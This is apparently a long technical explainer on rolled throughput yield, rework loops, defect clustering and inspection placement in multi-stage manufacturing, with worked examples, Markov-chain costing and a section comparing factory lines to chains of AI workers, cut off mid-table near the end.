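# Rolled Throughput Yield and Inspection Placement: Multi-Stage Manufacturing and Chains of AI Workers

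## Stages, defects, rework and checks

Rolled throughput yield is the probability that a unit of work passes through every stage of a process right the first time, without repair. Quality engineers use it for factory lines, where a product goes through many operations and each has a small chance of going wrong. The yield is usually lower than people expect because the chances multiply. If each of twenty stages gets 98% of its units right, only about 67% of units get through the whole line without a fault (0.98 to the twentieth power is 0.668). A supervisor looking at any one stage would see two faulty units in a hundred and probably move on, even though about a third of the line's units have a fault from at least one stage.

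The manufacturer can improve the stages, repair faulty units, throw them away, or add inspections along the line to catch them before more work goes into them. Each option costs money, and an inspection can easily cost more than it saves. The same calculations arise when several AI models work on a task in sequence, each building on the previous one's output.

### The parts of a factory line

A stage is one operation in a sequence. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) describes a circuit-board line in which one machine prints solder paste onto the bare board, another places the components, and an oven then melts the solder. The unit is the item that moves along the line, in this case one board.

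The American Society for Quality's *Quality Glossary* defines a defect as a failure to meet an intended requirement or a reasonable expectation for use. At the paste printer, too little solder accounted for 98% of the faults that the paste-inspection machine reported. Each board had about 390 pins, and this defect could occur at any of them. A board with five bad pins has five defects but counts as one faulty unit when yield is calculated.

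First-pass yield is the share of units entering a stage that leave it right the first time. *What are throughput yield (YTP) and rolled throughput yield (YRT)?*, a help page from the statistics software maker Minitab, uses a label factory as its example. Of 1,000 labels printed, 950 are acceptable, a first-pass yield of 95%. Of those 950, 800 are acceptable after lamination (84%), and of those 800, 700 are acceptable after cutting (88%).

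Rework means repeating or repairing work on a faulty unit so that it can continue. Scrap means discarding the unit together with the work already in it. Assembly Magazine gives an example in which 90 of 100 assembled parts work straight off the line, a first-pass yield of 90%. If the factory then repairs eight of the other ten, its final yield, which counts reworked units as good, is 98%. A manager who sees only the final yield can't tell that any units needed repair.

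Rework can stress a circuit board in ways that normal production does not and make it more likely to fail early, according to PCB007 Magazine. Rework also costs more the later it happens. Rao and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate that reworking a board costs ten times as much after the oven, and fifty times as much after the electrical test, as it does just after paste printing.

A check is any inspection, test or review that accepts or rejects a unit, and the stages between consecutive checks form a segment. The board line has a paste inspection after printing and a camera inspection after the oven, so component placement and the oven make up one segment. People then look again at the boards the camera rejects.

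A check can accept a faulty unit, which is called a miss (a Type II error), or reject a good one, which is called a false reject (a Type I error). False rejects can be very common. On the board line, the camera rejected about 0.4% of the pins. A human operator agreed with only about 4% of those rejections, and a second operator with a microscope cleared nearly a fifth of the pins the first had judged defective. If the microscope was right, the camera produced roughly thirty false rejects for every real defect it caught.

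That is more likely a cautious setting than a broken machine. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, studied the same kind of camera inspection at Siemens, where good boards that are rejected are called "false calls" and defective boards that pass are called "slips". They wanted a model to screen the camera's rejections before a person had to. Their target, which they describe as realistic for a shop floor, was to remove at least 40% of the false calls while letting through no more than 1% of the defective boards. A slip is worse than a false call because it sends a defective board to later stages, while a false call wastes a few minutes of an operator's time.

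An escape is a faulty unit that reaches the customer. A miss, in which a check passes a faulty unit, does not always lead to an escape, because a later check may catch the unit, and a line with no checks can have escapes but no misses. In one case investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Boeing 737 fuselage arrived at the company's Renton factory from a supplier in Kansas, and the arrival inspection found badly installed rivets, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*. To reach the rivets, workers had to open a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit. They opened it on 18 September 2023 without the required documentation and closed it the next day, as the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* recounts. The four bolts that should have secured it were missing.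 Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines, and three months later the plug came off in flight. The arrival inspection had caught the original defect, but the rework introduced a much worse one that no later check caught.

These ideas developed over about three decades. Armand Feigenbaum, the American quality expert who published *Total Quality Control* in 1961, used the term "hidden plant" for the share of every factory's capacity lost to not getting things right the first time. Quality Gurus gives his estimate as up to 40%, and in IndustryWeek's *Dr. Armand Feigenbaum on the Cost of Quality and the Hidden Factory* (1994) he put it at 20% to 40% in many American companies. This unrecorded capacity and cost is now usually called the hidden factory. Meanwhile, operations researchers were studying where to inspect. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964)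 treated the amount and location of inspection as variables in a cost problem. Its model is the earliest listed in the survey *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011). Industry more widely adopted these ideas in the 1980s, under pressure from foreign competitors. In Quality Magazine's *Leadership for Manufacturing in the 21st Century*, an engineer recalls first-pass yields in the 40% range at home, compared with 80% and 90% at rival firms. Motorola set out in 1981 to improve quality tenfold in five years, found that too slow, and in 1986 asked for a hundredfold improvement in four years. The programme became Six Sigma, which measures defects per million opportunities for one to occur. Purdue University credits its invention to the Motorola engineer Bill Smith.

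### Chains of AI workers

A chain of AI workers is a sequence of language-model calls, or of agents (models that choose their own actions and tools as they go), in which each worker's output becomes the next one's input. The handoff is the point where one worker passes its output to the next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes the simplest version, prompt chaining, in which, for example, one call writes an outline, a check tests it against set criteria, and another call writes the document from the outline. Splitting the job makes each call easier but the whole job slower. Other chains copy a whole department. *Work Agents* (2026) describes how MetaGPT follows the procedures of a software team, with a requirements document guiding the architecture and interface design before implementation and testing.

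Chains differ in how much each worker can see. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) examines strict pipelines, in which every worker after the first sees only its predecessor's output. This arrangement is closest to a factory line, because a worker who receives a bad unit cannot go back to the raw material.

Most of the factory vocabulary carries over directly.

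| Term | On a factory line | In a chain of AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One circuit board | One job, such as a report or a code change |
| Stage | Printing the solder paste | One model call or one agent's task |
| Handoff | The board moves to the next machine | One worker's output becomes the next one's input |
| Defect | Too little solder on a pin | A wrong figure, a function that fails |
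| Rework | Resoldering the pin | Calling the model again, often with comments |
| Scrap | Discarding the board | Abandoning the job and the computation spent on it |
| Check | A camera inspection | A test program, a second model or a human reviewer |
| Miss | The camera passes a bad joint | A reviewing model approves a wrong figure |
| False reject | The camera rejects a good joint | A test fails a correct answer over its format |
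| Escape | An aircraft leaves without its bolts | The client receives the wrong figure |

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, follow one wrong number through a chain of four workers that produces financial analysis. The Researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates from this figure that costs rose 8.3%. The Writer turns the rise into a sentence about cost headwinds and supply-chain disruption. The Reviewer, which has no source documents and can check only whether the text is internally consistent, approves the report as sound. The Researcher's stage produced the defect, the next two stages did competent work on a faulty unit, and the Reviewer missed the defect and let it escape.

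Step error is the probability that an AI worker gets its stage wrong when its input was right. It equals one minus the stage's first-pass yield, if that yield is measured only on correct inputs. The Analyst's false growth rate does not count towards its step error, because the Analyst started from a figure that was already wrong.

People use "verification" loosely for AI systems, and some of what they call verification would not count as a check in a factory. *VReAct* (2026) sets two useful conditions. First, the verdict must come from a component separate from the one that produced the work. This can be ordinary program logic, a separate model, or at minimum a separate call with restricted input. Second, the controlling program must enforce the verdict, so that the producer cannot ignore it. A model that rereads its own draft while writing it meets neither condition.

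### Where the comparison strains

Software is cheap to copy and run again, and a failed model call leaves its input unchanged. A manufacturer can't reuse a circuit board in the same way once its solder has set, so each repeated trial would need a new set of parts. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) reports 219 trials of a three-stage physics analysis and counts the failures at each stage, including 25 in separating signal from background and 57 in the categorisation that followed.

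A second run is often a fresh random draw as well. In *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025), a chain that designs optical chips did consistently better with five tries than with one. At one level of difficulty, the extra tries cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate by 11% at one stage and 15% at another, which suggests that many of the failures were random. But this score counts a success if any of the five tries is right. To get the same gain in practice, someone or something has to pick out the right try, so good checks are more valuable when reruns cost little.

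The other difference is that "defect" often has no sharp definition in AI work. A pin has too little solder if the measured volume falls below a limit, and two inspectors with the same gauge should agree. For a legal brief or a summary of a patient's history, there may be no such limit. Singh and Pawar chose finance because its numbers are unambiguously right or wrong, and they warn that detection rates may differ in medicine or law.

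The problem appears even in chip design, one of the most exact engineering fields. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) examined what passes between stages in 63 AI systems. Checker outputs appeared in 52, but an explicit reference to compare against appeared in only two. The rest mostly generate a candidate from a specification and check it without an independent standard, so a design can fail a requirement missing from the specification without anyone noticing. Anthropic makes a similar point about code, saying that automated tests show whether it works but people still have to judge whether it suits the wider system. An AI stage's first-pass yield therefore depends partly on who or what judged the output, so yields from different chains may not be comparable.

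### The example line

An invented line, simple enough to work through by hand, makes the costs concrete.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Stages | 6 |
| First-pass yield of each stage | 95% |
| Cost of each stage, per unit | 10 |
| Cost of a check, per unit checked | 4 |
| Cost of an escape | 300 |
| After a rejection | The unit repeats its whole segment |
| Misses and false rejects | None, until stated otherwise |

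The 95% success rate applies to units that arrive without a fault, and it is the same at every stage regardless of what happened before. Later stages neither fix a fault nor reveal it. Repeating a stage costs another 10 and again succeeds 95% of the time. For example, a unit rejected by a check after the third stage goes back to the first stage, which adds 30 for repeating the three stages and 4 for the new check. No units are scrapped. Perfect checks are unrealistic, but they keep the first calculations simple, and a large share of the models in the survey by Shetwan and colleagues use the same assumption.

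With no checks, 1,000 units cost 60,000 to make. About 735 come out right, since 0.95 to the sixth power is 0.735. The other 265 reach customers, and these escapes cost 300 each. That totals roughly 79,500, more than the line spends on production.

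## Measuring the yield of a multi-stage process

The example line's rolled throughput yield of 73.5% came from stage yields fixed in advance. On a real line, an engineer must calculate those yields from production records.

### Counting units at each stage

The engineer needs four counts for each stage: units that entered, units that came out right the first time, units reworked and units scrapped. Any three give the fourth. The first-pass yield is

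(units in − units reworked − units scrapped) ÷ units in

and the product of the first-pass yields is the rolled throughput yield. Reworked units count among the units entering the next stage.

Suppose the example line has a check after every stage, and faulty units repeat the stage until they are right. Each stage takes in 1,000 units, gets 950 right the first time and reworks 50, so its first-pass yield is 95%. The rolled throughput yield is still 73.5%, but all 1,000 units leave the line good, so the final yield is 100%.

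ISSSP, a society for Six Sigma practitioners, gives a less uniform example. The line in this example has six operations, but the third, fourth and fifth run in parallel, so each unit passes through only one of them.

| Operation | Units in | Reworked | Scrapped | First-pass yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 12 | 96.0% |
| 2 | 288 | 18 | 5 | 92.0% |
| 3, 4 and 5 together | 283 | 25 | 7 | 88.7% |
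| 6 | 276 | 27 | 1 | 89.9% |

Of the 300 units that started, 275 finished, a final yield of 91.7%, but the rolled throughput yield is 70.4%. This calculation treats the parallel operations as one stage and pools their counts, because multiplying their separate yields (87%, 89% and 91%) would give about 70% for the block, as if every unit had gone through all three.

Reworked units can fail again, and there is more than one way to count those failures. In another example, ISSSP takes a stage that receives 100 units, scraps 10 and reworks 5, for a first-pass yield of 85%. It then subtracts the failures on the second pass too, which gives a "true" yield of 80%. The lower figure captures more of the waste, but the probability that a unit gets through right the first time is still 85%. It seems cleaner to leave repeat failures out of the first-pass yield and record them separately, since they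 affect the cost of rework.

### The hidden factory

The gap between final yield and rolled throughput yield is the usual measure of the hidden factory. The gap is 26.5 percentage points on the example line and about 21 on ISSSP's. Dummies' *How to Measure Yield for Six Sigma* gives a tyre-inflation example with a final yield of 98.6% and a yield of 70.7% without rework, and puts the hidden factory at 27.9% of production.

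The gap counts units and is a poor measure of how much work they took. On the example line, about 265 units in 1,000 need at least one repeat. But each repeat covers a single stage, so the line performs about 6,316 stage operations instead of 6,000, an increase of only about 5%. If a repair took ten times as long as the original operation, the same gap would mean a much larger loss of capacity.

*Measuring the cost of quality* (Schmahl, Dessouky and Rucker, 1997) measured the lost effort directly, by analysing how support staff spent their time at a manufacturer of precision machined parts. Staff outside the quality department spent 15% to 18% of their effort on faults found inside the factory. Feigenbaum arrived at his idea in a similar way. At a General Electric plant in the early 1960s, he judged that 30% of the activity he saw was unplanned and did nothing for the customer, according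 to Walsh's *How to find and fix hidden factories*. These figures include work that never appears in a count of reworked units, such as the time a supervisor spends finding out what went wrong.

### Counting defects instead of units

Tracking first-pass results at every stage requires a lot of record-keeping. According to iSixSigma, a website for quality practitioners, many companies drop rolled throughput yield after a short time because it is impractical for a fairly complex process, and measures based on defects usually work better for them. Many factories already log defects, and these records offer a quicker way to calculate yield.

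Defects per unit is the number of defects divided by the number of units. Call it D, and suppose the defects could occur at any of n places on a unit, independently and with the same small probability D/n at each place. The chance that a unit has no defect anywhere is (1 − D/n) to the power n. As n grows, this approaches

yield = e^(−D)

where e is about 2.718. The same result comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of independent, rare events. The yield is its value for zero events.

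On the example line, 50 first-pass failures at each of six stages make 300 defects in 1,000 units, so D is 0.3. The shortcut gives e^(−0.3), or 74.1%, while the exact answer is 73.5%. The shortcut is slightly high because it allows a unit to have two defects at one stage, which would leave a few more units with none. Here, a unit can fail each stage only once on its first pass.

The shortcut is convenient because you can add the defects per unit from each step instead of multiplying the yields. iSixSigma gives the example of a process with 0.10, 0.05 and 0.008 defects per unit at its three steps. The total is 0.158, so the rolled throughput yield is e^(−0.158), or 85.4%.

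Adding defects per unit across stages also shows which stage contributes most to the total. A ten-step example in Florida International University's *Six Sigma Measurements* (2012) has 0.739 defects per unit in total and a rolled throughput yield of 47.8%. The tenth step has the most defects, 88, but they come from 1,200 units. The ninth has 35 defects in only 234 units, or 0.150 per unit, a fifth of the total. Eliminating the ninth step's defects would raise the rolled throughput yield to about 55%, compared with about 51% for the tenth's. The counts at the ten steps come from different numbers of units, so an engineer can estimate the yield from separate records without following one batch through every step.

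A long line can have a lower rolled throughput yield than a short one even when its stages are better. The example line, with six stages at 95%, has a rolled throughput yield of 73.5%, while a line with twenty stages at 98% has one of 67%. Normalized yield removes the effect of length. It is the geometric mean of the stage yields, or the rolled throughput yield raised to the power 1/m, where m is the number of stages. It is 95% and 98% for these two lines, and 92.9% for the ten-step process.

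Normalized yield depends on what counts as a stage. If the owner of the example line split each stage into two on paper, the normalized yield would rise from 95% to 97.5% without any change on the factory floor. Normalized yields are therefore comparable between lines only to the extent that people agree on where one stage ends and the next begins.

### Errors in the counts

The easiest mistake is to divide units out by units in at each stage and multiply the results. ISSSP shows what happens with a line that starts 100 units and has 95, 85 and 80 left after its three steps:

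95/100 × 85/95 × 80/85 = 80/100

When each stage's ratio of good units out to units in is multiplied together, the intermediate counts cancel, leaving the good units at the end divided by the units started. This is the final yield, which includes repaired units, so it equals the rolled throughput yield only if the line does no rework. In Minitab's example, a label factory prints 1,000 labels and ends with 700 acceptable ones. Its rolled throughput yield is 70% if no labels were repaired and lower if any were.

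Unrecorded repairs are harder to spot. An operator who straightens a component by hand and sends the board on has reworked it, even if nobody records the repair. Dummies describes such fixes becoming accepted as "just the way we do it". Suppose operators at each stage of the example line repair 30 of the 50 faulty units without recording it. The records then show a first-pass yield of 98% at every stage and a rolled throughput yield of 88.6%, which is fifteen points too high. A company that starts recording these repairs should expect its measured yield to fall at first.

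Defects per opportunity, which Six Sigma multiplies by a million, can mislead in another way, because it depends on how the analyst counts opportunities. It is the number of defects divided by the number of units and again by the number of places on each unit where a defect could occur. In one of Florida International University's examples, 80 units have 74 defects. With 60 opportunities on each unit, the defect rate is 1.5%. If the analyst counts 600 opportunities instead, perhaps by including every property of every solder joint, the rate falls to 0.15% even though the product is no better. Defects per unit is 0.925 either way, so it is the safer figure to ask for.

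Sources define "first time yield" differently. ISSSP defines it as good units out over units in, which includes repaired units. Dummies uses it for a yield that excludes rework. Valentine's *Process Yield Statistics and Distributions*, written for the circuit-board industry, also uses it for units that pass a process without defects. Anyone comparing two factories' yields first has to find out whether each counts repaired units as good.

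### When the multiplication rule holds

The multiplication rule is exact if each stage's yield is conditional on the earlier stages, meaning it is measured only on units that have needed no rework so far. If 950 of 1,000 units pass the first stage and 925 of those 950 pass the second, then 92.5% have passed both, whatever caused the faults. The counts cancel here too, but the result is the share of units with a clean record. A factory that tracks units by serial number can count the clean records directly instead of multiplying.

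Most factories have stage averages instead, which include units that an earlier stage repaired. Multiplying these averages gives the right answer if a unit's history is unrelated to its chance of passing the next stage. This is doubtful, because a warped board may cause problems at every machine, and the stress of rework can cause new faults. *Statistical process control of manufacturing systems with correlated stages* used data from a major electronics manufacturer's circuit-board line and found that managers and engineers can miss important opportunities to improve quality if they ignore the links between stages.

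An extreme case shows how far off the product can be. Suppose that 90% of units never fail, and the other 10% fail each stage half the time. The average yield at every stage is 95%, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. All of the first group and one in 64 of the second pass all six stages, so the true rolled throughput yield is 90.2%. The product of the stage averages is 73.5%, as before.

| Stage | Average yield, all units | Clean records before the stage | Clean records after it | Conditional yield |
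|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 95% | 950 | 925 | 97.4% |
| 3 | 95% | 925 | 913 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 95% | 913 | 906 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 95% | 906 | 903 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 95% | 903 | 902 | 99.8% |

The conditional yields rise along the line because most of the defect-prone units have already failed once and are no longer counted. There are still 300 defects per 1,000 units, but they fall on 98 units instead of the 265 implied by multiplying the stage yields. With no checks, the example line's escapes would cost about 29,500 instead of 79,500, so an engineer who relied on the multiplied yields would overestimate the benefit of inspection.

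Six stages that average 95% could have a rolled throughput yield anywhere from 70% to 95%. The yield is 70% if no unit fails more than once, because the six groups of failures then add up to 30% of the units. It is 95% if the same 5% of units fail at every stage. Stage averages alone can't narrow this range.

Defects can also cluster within a single stage, as when a clogged stencil leaves five pins short of solder on one board. First-pass yield calculated by counting units accounts for this, but the defects-per-unit shortcut does not. In a column for the Pyzdek Institute, the quality consultant Thomas Pyzdek compares two lines that each have five defects in 100 opportunities, with ten opportunities per unit. The unit yield is 50% on one line and 90% on the other, presumably because the defects are spread over five units on the first and are all on one unit on the second. Both lines have 0.5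 defects per unit, so the shortcut gives 61% for both.

Pyzdek's column treats the two lines as equally capable, which is fair if each defect costs $100 to fix. For a customer who receives the units unrepaired, the second line is much better.

### The negative binomial model

Chipmakers found early on that defects cluster. A chip with one fatal defect is normally scrap, so its yield is the probability of having none, and e^(−D) was the natural first model. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, reports that this model greatly underestimated the yield of large chips. Boning (2008) gives the physical reason in an MIT lecture from *Control of Manufacturing Processes*. A processing chamber may release several particles at once, and they land close together. Once one particle has ruined a chip, others that land on it do no further harm, so more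 of the remaining chips escape damage.

B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs proposed a solution in 1964, which was to let the expected number of defects vary from chip to chip. Stapper (1973), in *Defect density distribution for LSI yield calculations*, measured defect densities at IBM and found that they appeared to follow gamma distributions, a family of curves for positive quantities that ranges from a narrow hump to a steep decline with a long tail.

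The yield formula then takes three steps. A chip that expects λ defects works with probability e^(−λ). Across all chips, λ follows a gamma distribution with mean D and shape α, so the density at λ is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−αλ/D). Averaging e^(−λ) over this distribution gives

yield = (1 + D/α)^(−α)

The number of defects per chip in this model follows a negative binomial distribution, which gives the model its name. The cluster parameter α is small when clustering is strong. As α grows, the formula approaches e^(−D). Bogdanov and colleagues give typical α values of 0.3 to 7 and treat clustering as negligible when α is above 4 or 5.

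| Clustering | Yield at 0.3 defects per unit | Yield at 3 defects per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 5.0% |
| α = 5 | 74.7% | 9.5% |
| α = 1 | 76.9% | 25.0% |
| α = 0.4 | 79.9% | 42.5% |

At 0.3 defects per unit, even fairly strong clustering moves the yield by only a few points. At 3 defects per unit, clustering changes it greatly, and the effect at α = 5 is no longer negligible. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), a Berkeley course text, likewise advises that e^(−D) is accurate for small chips and for fewer than one expected defect per chip. It adds that the formula remains good enough for estimating how a small reduction in defects would change the yield.

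The model also works outside chipmaking. *A Clustered Yield Model for SMT Boards and MCM's* (Tegethoff and Chen, 1995) tested it on four high-volume circuit boards at Hewlett-Packard. The largest board had 11,490 solder joints, and a model that assumed independent defects predicted less than a tenth of its actual yield. The clustered model, with α = 0.4, came within 2% of the actual yield.

Tegethoff and Chen used that board and one other to estimate α, so the remaining two provide a fairer test. For one of these, the clustered model predicted 105% of the actual yield, and the independent model predicted 44%. For the other, a less densely packed board, the clustered model predicted only 65% and the independent model 32%. The cluster parameter evidently doesn't transfer well between different kinds of product.

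Bad solder joints clustered, while cracked, misplaced or reversed components were close enough to independent. Tegethoff and Chen calculated a separate yield for each group and multiplied the two yields. The same approach suits a line where one stage produces defects in bursts and the others don't.

An engineer can estimate α from the mean number of defects per unit, D, and the variance, s²:

α = D² ÷ (s² − D)

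In the extreme case above, where a tenth of the units have all the defects, D is 0.3 and the variance is 0.96. That gives an α of about 0.14 and a predicted yield of 85%. The true yield is 90.2%, so the prediction is too low, but much closer than the shortcut's 74.1%. The remaining error arises because a gamma distribution spreads units smoothly from good to bad, while this population has two separate groups with nothing in between.

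### Testing for clustering

The most direct test needs records for individual units. At each stage, the engineer compares the first-pass yield of units that an earlier stage reworked with that of the other units. In the extreme case, the second stage's first-pass yield is 50% for previously reworked units and 97.4% for the others. If the two figures are close at every stage, multiplying the stage averages is reasonably safe.

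An engineer who has only the number of defects on each finished unit can compare the variance of those counts with their mean. The variance divided by the mean, called the index of dispersion, equals 1 for a Poisson distribution, according to NIST, the US standards institute. A ratio well above 1 means that defects cluster. *qcc.overdispersion.test*, part of a statistics package by Luca Scrucca, formally tests for clustering by multiplying the ratio by one less than the number of units and comparing the result with a chi-square distribution.

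Minitab's *Interpret the key results for Goodness-of-Fit Test for Poisson* uses a sample of 300 units with a mean of 0.537 defects per unit.

| Defects on the unit | Units observed | Units expected if defects were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 213 | 175.4 |
| 1 | 41 | 94.1 |
| 2 | 18 | 25.3 |
| 3 or more | 28 | 5.2 |

The sample has more perfect units, and far more units with several defects, than independent defects would produce. The variance is 0.93, so the index of dispersion is 1.74. Multiplying the index by 299 gives about 519, whereas independent defects would give a value above 340 only about one time in twenty. The shortcut gives a yield of 58.5% for this sample, and the negative binomial formula, with α at 0.73, gives 67%. The actual yield was 71%.

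Some factories record only how many units failed each day or week. Minitab's *Overview for P Chart Diagnostic* describes a similar test for these counts, which compares the observed variation in the failure rate with the variation expected from chance alone. Valentine applied it to eight weeks of circuit-board production. For one process the ratio was 104%, and the test would have signalled clustering at 244%. With so few weeks, only very uneven weekly failure rates could have pushed the ratio to that limit. The test can also miss the extreme case, because the weekly failure rate stays steady if a tenth of the units are troublesome every week.

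The order in which units come off the line can reveal a bad batch or a drifting machine. Leachman describes a method for chips that is easy to apply elsewhere. Neighbouring units are grouped in pairs, and a pair counts as good only if both units are good. If faults were independent and 73.5% of single units passed, 54% of pairs would pass. A clearly higher pass rate for pairs means that faults come in runs.

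Runs of faults also tell us about the units that passed. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* examined 77,000 IBM microprocessors and grouped the chips that passed their first test by how many of their neighbours on the silicon wafer had failed. Chips with many failed neighbours were more likely to fail early in use.

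## Costing rework loops

A unit that fails a check takes up machine and inspection time again, and may fail again. The cost of rework therefore depends on how many times, on average, a unit goes through a segment before it passes.

### The expected number of passes

Let Y be the yield of a segment, meaning the probability that a unit gets through all its stages right in one pass, and let E be the expected number of passes. Every unit makes one pass. With probability 1 − Y the check rejects it, and the unit starts the segment again with the same prospects as before, so it needs another E passes on average:

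E = 1 + (1 − Y) × E

Solving for E gives 1/Y.

If the example line has one check, after stage 6, the whole line is one segment with a yield of 73.5%, and every stage processes 1.36 units for each good unit that leaves. With checks after stages 3 and 6, each segment has a yield of 85.7%, and every stage processes only 1.17 units per good unit.

Each pass through a segment costs the sum of its stages and its check, and dividing that sum by Y gives the segment's cost per good unit. With one check at the end, the cost is 64/0.735 = 87.1, including 23 for rework. With two checks, it is 2 × 34/0.857 = 79.3, including 11 for rework. Shorter segments reduce repeated work, but each extra check adds cost. False rejects also add rework, because a good unit that fails a check repeats the segment.

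These are averages, and individual units vary a lot. With one check at the end, 26.5% of units need at least two passes, 7% need at least three and about 2% need at least four.

The formula also assumes that a rejected unit is as likely to pass next time as a new one. This assumption can be badly wrong when faults are clustered. In the extreme case from the previous section, where a tenth of the units have all the defects, each of those units needs 64 passes on average. The average over all units is then 7.3 passes (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 64) instead of 1.36.

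### How rework limits output

Suppose each stage of the example line can process 100 units an hour. Without checks, 100 units leave the line every hour, and 73.5 of them are good. With one check at the end, only the 73.5 good units leave, because the rejected units take up the remaining capacity. With checks after stages 3 and 6, the line can deliver 85.7 good units an hour.

Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, states that, in general, a line delivering *a* units an hour is stable only if every station in each segment can handle *a*/Y units an hour. The bottleneck is the station with the least capacity relative to its load.

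Rework can move the bottleneck. Suppose stage 5 can process only 90 units an hour and the other stages can still process 100. Without checks, stage 5 limits the line to 90 units an hour. With a single check after stage 3, the first three stages have to process 1.17 units for each one they pass on, so they can supply only 85.7 an hour and become the bottleneck. The line delivers fewer units in total but more good ones, 73.5 an hour instead of 66.2.

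The condition also applies to the check. If the check can inspect only 80 units an hour, it passes 68.6 of them, and the line's good output falls to about 59 an hour, which is lower than with no check.

Biller, Li and colleagues (2008) give a more realistic example in *Bottlenecks in Production Lines with Rework*, using a line of ten machines where parts that fail after the seventh go through two repair machines and rejoin at the fourth. They define the bottleneck as the machine whose improvement would raise output most. When 80% of parts were good, the bottleneck was the first repair machine. At 85% it was the sixth machine on the main line, at 90% the eighth, and at 95% the first machine on the main line. The sixth machine was more reliable than the first, but it had to process the repaired parts again. A factory that improves its quality may therefore need to move its spare capacity elsewhere.

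Many factories estimate output by multiplying a machine's capacity by its availability (the share of time it is working) and its final yield. This leaves out time spent on rework. *Performance of Production Cells with Scrap and Reworks* (Hajji, Dhouib and Gharbi, 2026) models a machine that makes, inspects and reworks its own parts. In the base case, 11% of inspections led to rework and 5% to scrap. The final yield was 94.4%, but only 84.0% of the machine's working cycles ended in a good part, so the usual estimate was 12% too high. The error reached 25% when a fifth of inspections led to rework, which matches the 1/Y formula, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. *Modelling KPIs of multi-product manufacturing systems*, a second 2026 paper by the same group, found an error of more than 14% for a machine that made two products.

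Rework also makes the flow of units irregular, which could lower output further by leaving some stations idle while queues build up at others. Raviv tested this by simulating lines that held a fixed number of units, with a new one entering only when a finished one left. With constant processing times and an average of two units per station, 30-machine lines reached more than 99.5% of their theoretical output, so irregular rework alone did little harm. But when the standard deviation of processing times was twice the mean, output fell to between 70% and 79% of the theoretical figure, and lines needed about ten units per station to get back above 95%.

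### A Markov chain for rework and scrap

The 1/Y formula does not hold when a factory scraps some units or when rework succeeds less often than first-time work. An absorbing Markov chain can model both cases. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. An absorbing state is one that a unit never leaves, such as "finished" or "scrapped".

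In the example line with checks after stages 3 and 6, units that fail the first check repeat stages 1 to 3 as before. But suppose stages 4 to 6 are hard to redo. A first rework of these stages succeeds 60% of the time and a second 45%, and the factory scraps a unit after two failed reworks. Each rework attempt needs its own state, because the current state is the chain's only record of how often a unit has failed.

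| From | Stages 1–3 | Stages 4–6 | First rework | Second rework | Finished | Scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1–3 | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stages 4–6 | 0 | 0 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.857 | 0 |
| First rework | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Second rework | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scrapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table is the transition matrix. Call its top-left block Q, the four rows and four columns that describe moves between working states. The entries of Q squared are the probabilities of moving between these states in two steps, the entries of Q cubed cover three steps, and so on. Adding them all up gives the expected number of visits to each state:

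N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit a unit makes to the state it starts in, and N is the fundamental matrix. The first row of N shows that a unit makes, on average, 1.166 passes through stages 1 to 3, one first pass through stages 4 to 6, 0.143 first reworks and 0.057 second reworks. Each visit includes three stages and a check and costs 34, so the total is 80.4 per unit started.

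Multiplying N by the top-right block of the table (the moves from working states to "finished" and "scrapped") gives the probability of each ending. About 96.9% of units finish and 3.1% are scrapped, so the cost per good unit is 80.4/0.969, or 83.1. The factory must start about 1,032 units to get 1,000 good ones. Pillai and Chandrasekharan (2008), in *An absorbing Markov chain model for production systems with rework and scrapping*, use this kind of chain to estimate how much raw material a factory needs.

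Fallah Nezhad and Akhavan Niaki (2010), in *Absorbing Markov Chain Models to Determine Optimum Process Target Levels*, present similar chains for one- and two-stage lines, with separate success rates for reworked items. They also correct an earlier two-stage model that counted second-stage scrap twice. That model multiplied the selling price by the probability of finishing from the first stage, which already accounts for every second-stage outcome, and then again by the chance of acceptance at the second stage.

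### When to stop reworking

ISSSP recommends scrapping a part after a certain number of reworks but does not say how to choose that number. We can calculate it from the chain. Suppose the success rate of rework keeps falling by 15 percentage points per attempt, to 30% on the third and 15% on the fourth.

| Reworks allowed | Units that finish | Cost per good unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7% | 85.91 |
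| 1 | 94.3% | 83.25 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 83.05 |
| 3 | 97.8% | 83.34 |
| 4 | 98.1% | 83.82 |

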